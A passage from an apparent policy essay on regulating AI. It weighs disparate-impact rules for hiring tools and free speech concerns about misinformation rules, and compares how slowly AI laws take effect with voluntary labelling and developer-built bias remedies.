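Another objection is that disparate-impact rules push employers towards quotas. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results could discriminate in another way, by selecting people by race to even out the results. The usual reply is that unequal results are only the start of such a case. An employer can defend a practice that the job requires, unless it has refused an equally good alternative that harms fewer people. Software makes alternatives easier to find because an employer can run the same applications through several models and compare the gaps. In principle, the rules also protect white applicants from tools that favour Black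 names, as most newer models did in Gao's audit. I find the reply convincing where the law allows that defence, but a rule that required equal selection rates would deserve the criticism.

Rules against misinformation raise free speech concerns because a government that punishes falsehoods has to decide what is false. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong shows that governments can have reasons to mislead. Marking AI-generated content avoids most of this problem because it applies equally to true and false content, and notes on posts add information without removing anything. The danger to free speech is greater when platforms face penalties for failing to reduce vaguely defined risks, because their safest course is to delete doubtful posts. Moderation software wrongly flags African American English more often than standard English, so stricter moderation could silence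 Black users the most.

### Remedies compared with the growth of AI use

Generative AI reached more than half the population within three years. Rules for it have taken about that long to go from adoption to their starting dates, and some have become weaker on the way:

| Rule | Adopted | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring audits | 2021 | July 2023 (enforcement) |
| EU marking of AI content | June 2024 | August 2026, December 2026 for older tools |
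| Colorado's law on automated decisions | May 2024, replaced May 2026 | January 2027 |
| EU duties on high-risk hiring tools | June 2024 | December 2027 |

The software changes much faster than the law. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, a month after the EU adopted the AI Act, and GPT-5.4 mini was available by March 2026, 21 months before the Act's duties on hiring tools begin. Some of the delay is reasonable, because rules are hard to follow without technical standards. But Karvonen and Marks note that LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, already use AI in recruitment.

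Voluntary remedies have spread unevenly. Four of the five platforms labelled a larger share of AI-made posts in March 2026 than five months earlier. That is quick compared with legislation, but even the best platform left a third of these posts unlabelled. By contrast, Google's AI Overviews spread to most of the world in about a year.

Remedies that developers build into a model could keep pace best, because they reach every user with the next update. An instruction against bias can spread this way, but it failed in realistic tests. Editing the model's internals worked much better and could spread just as fast, but none of these laws specifically requires it.
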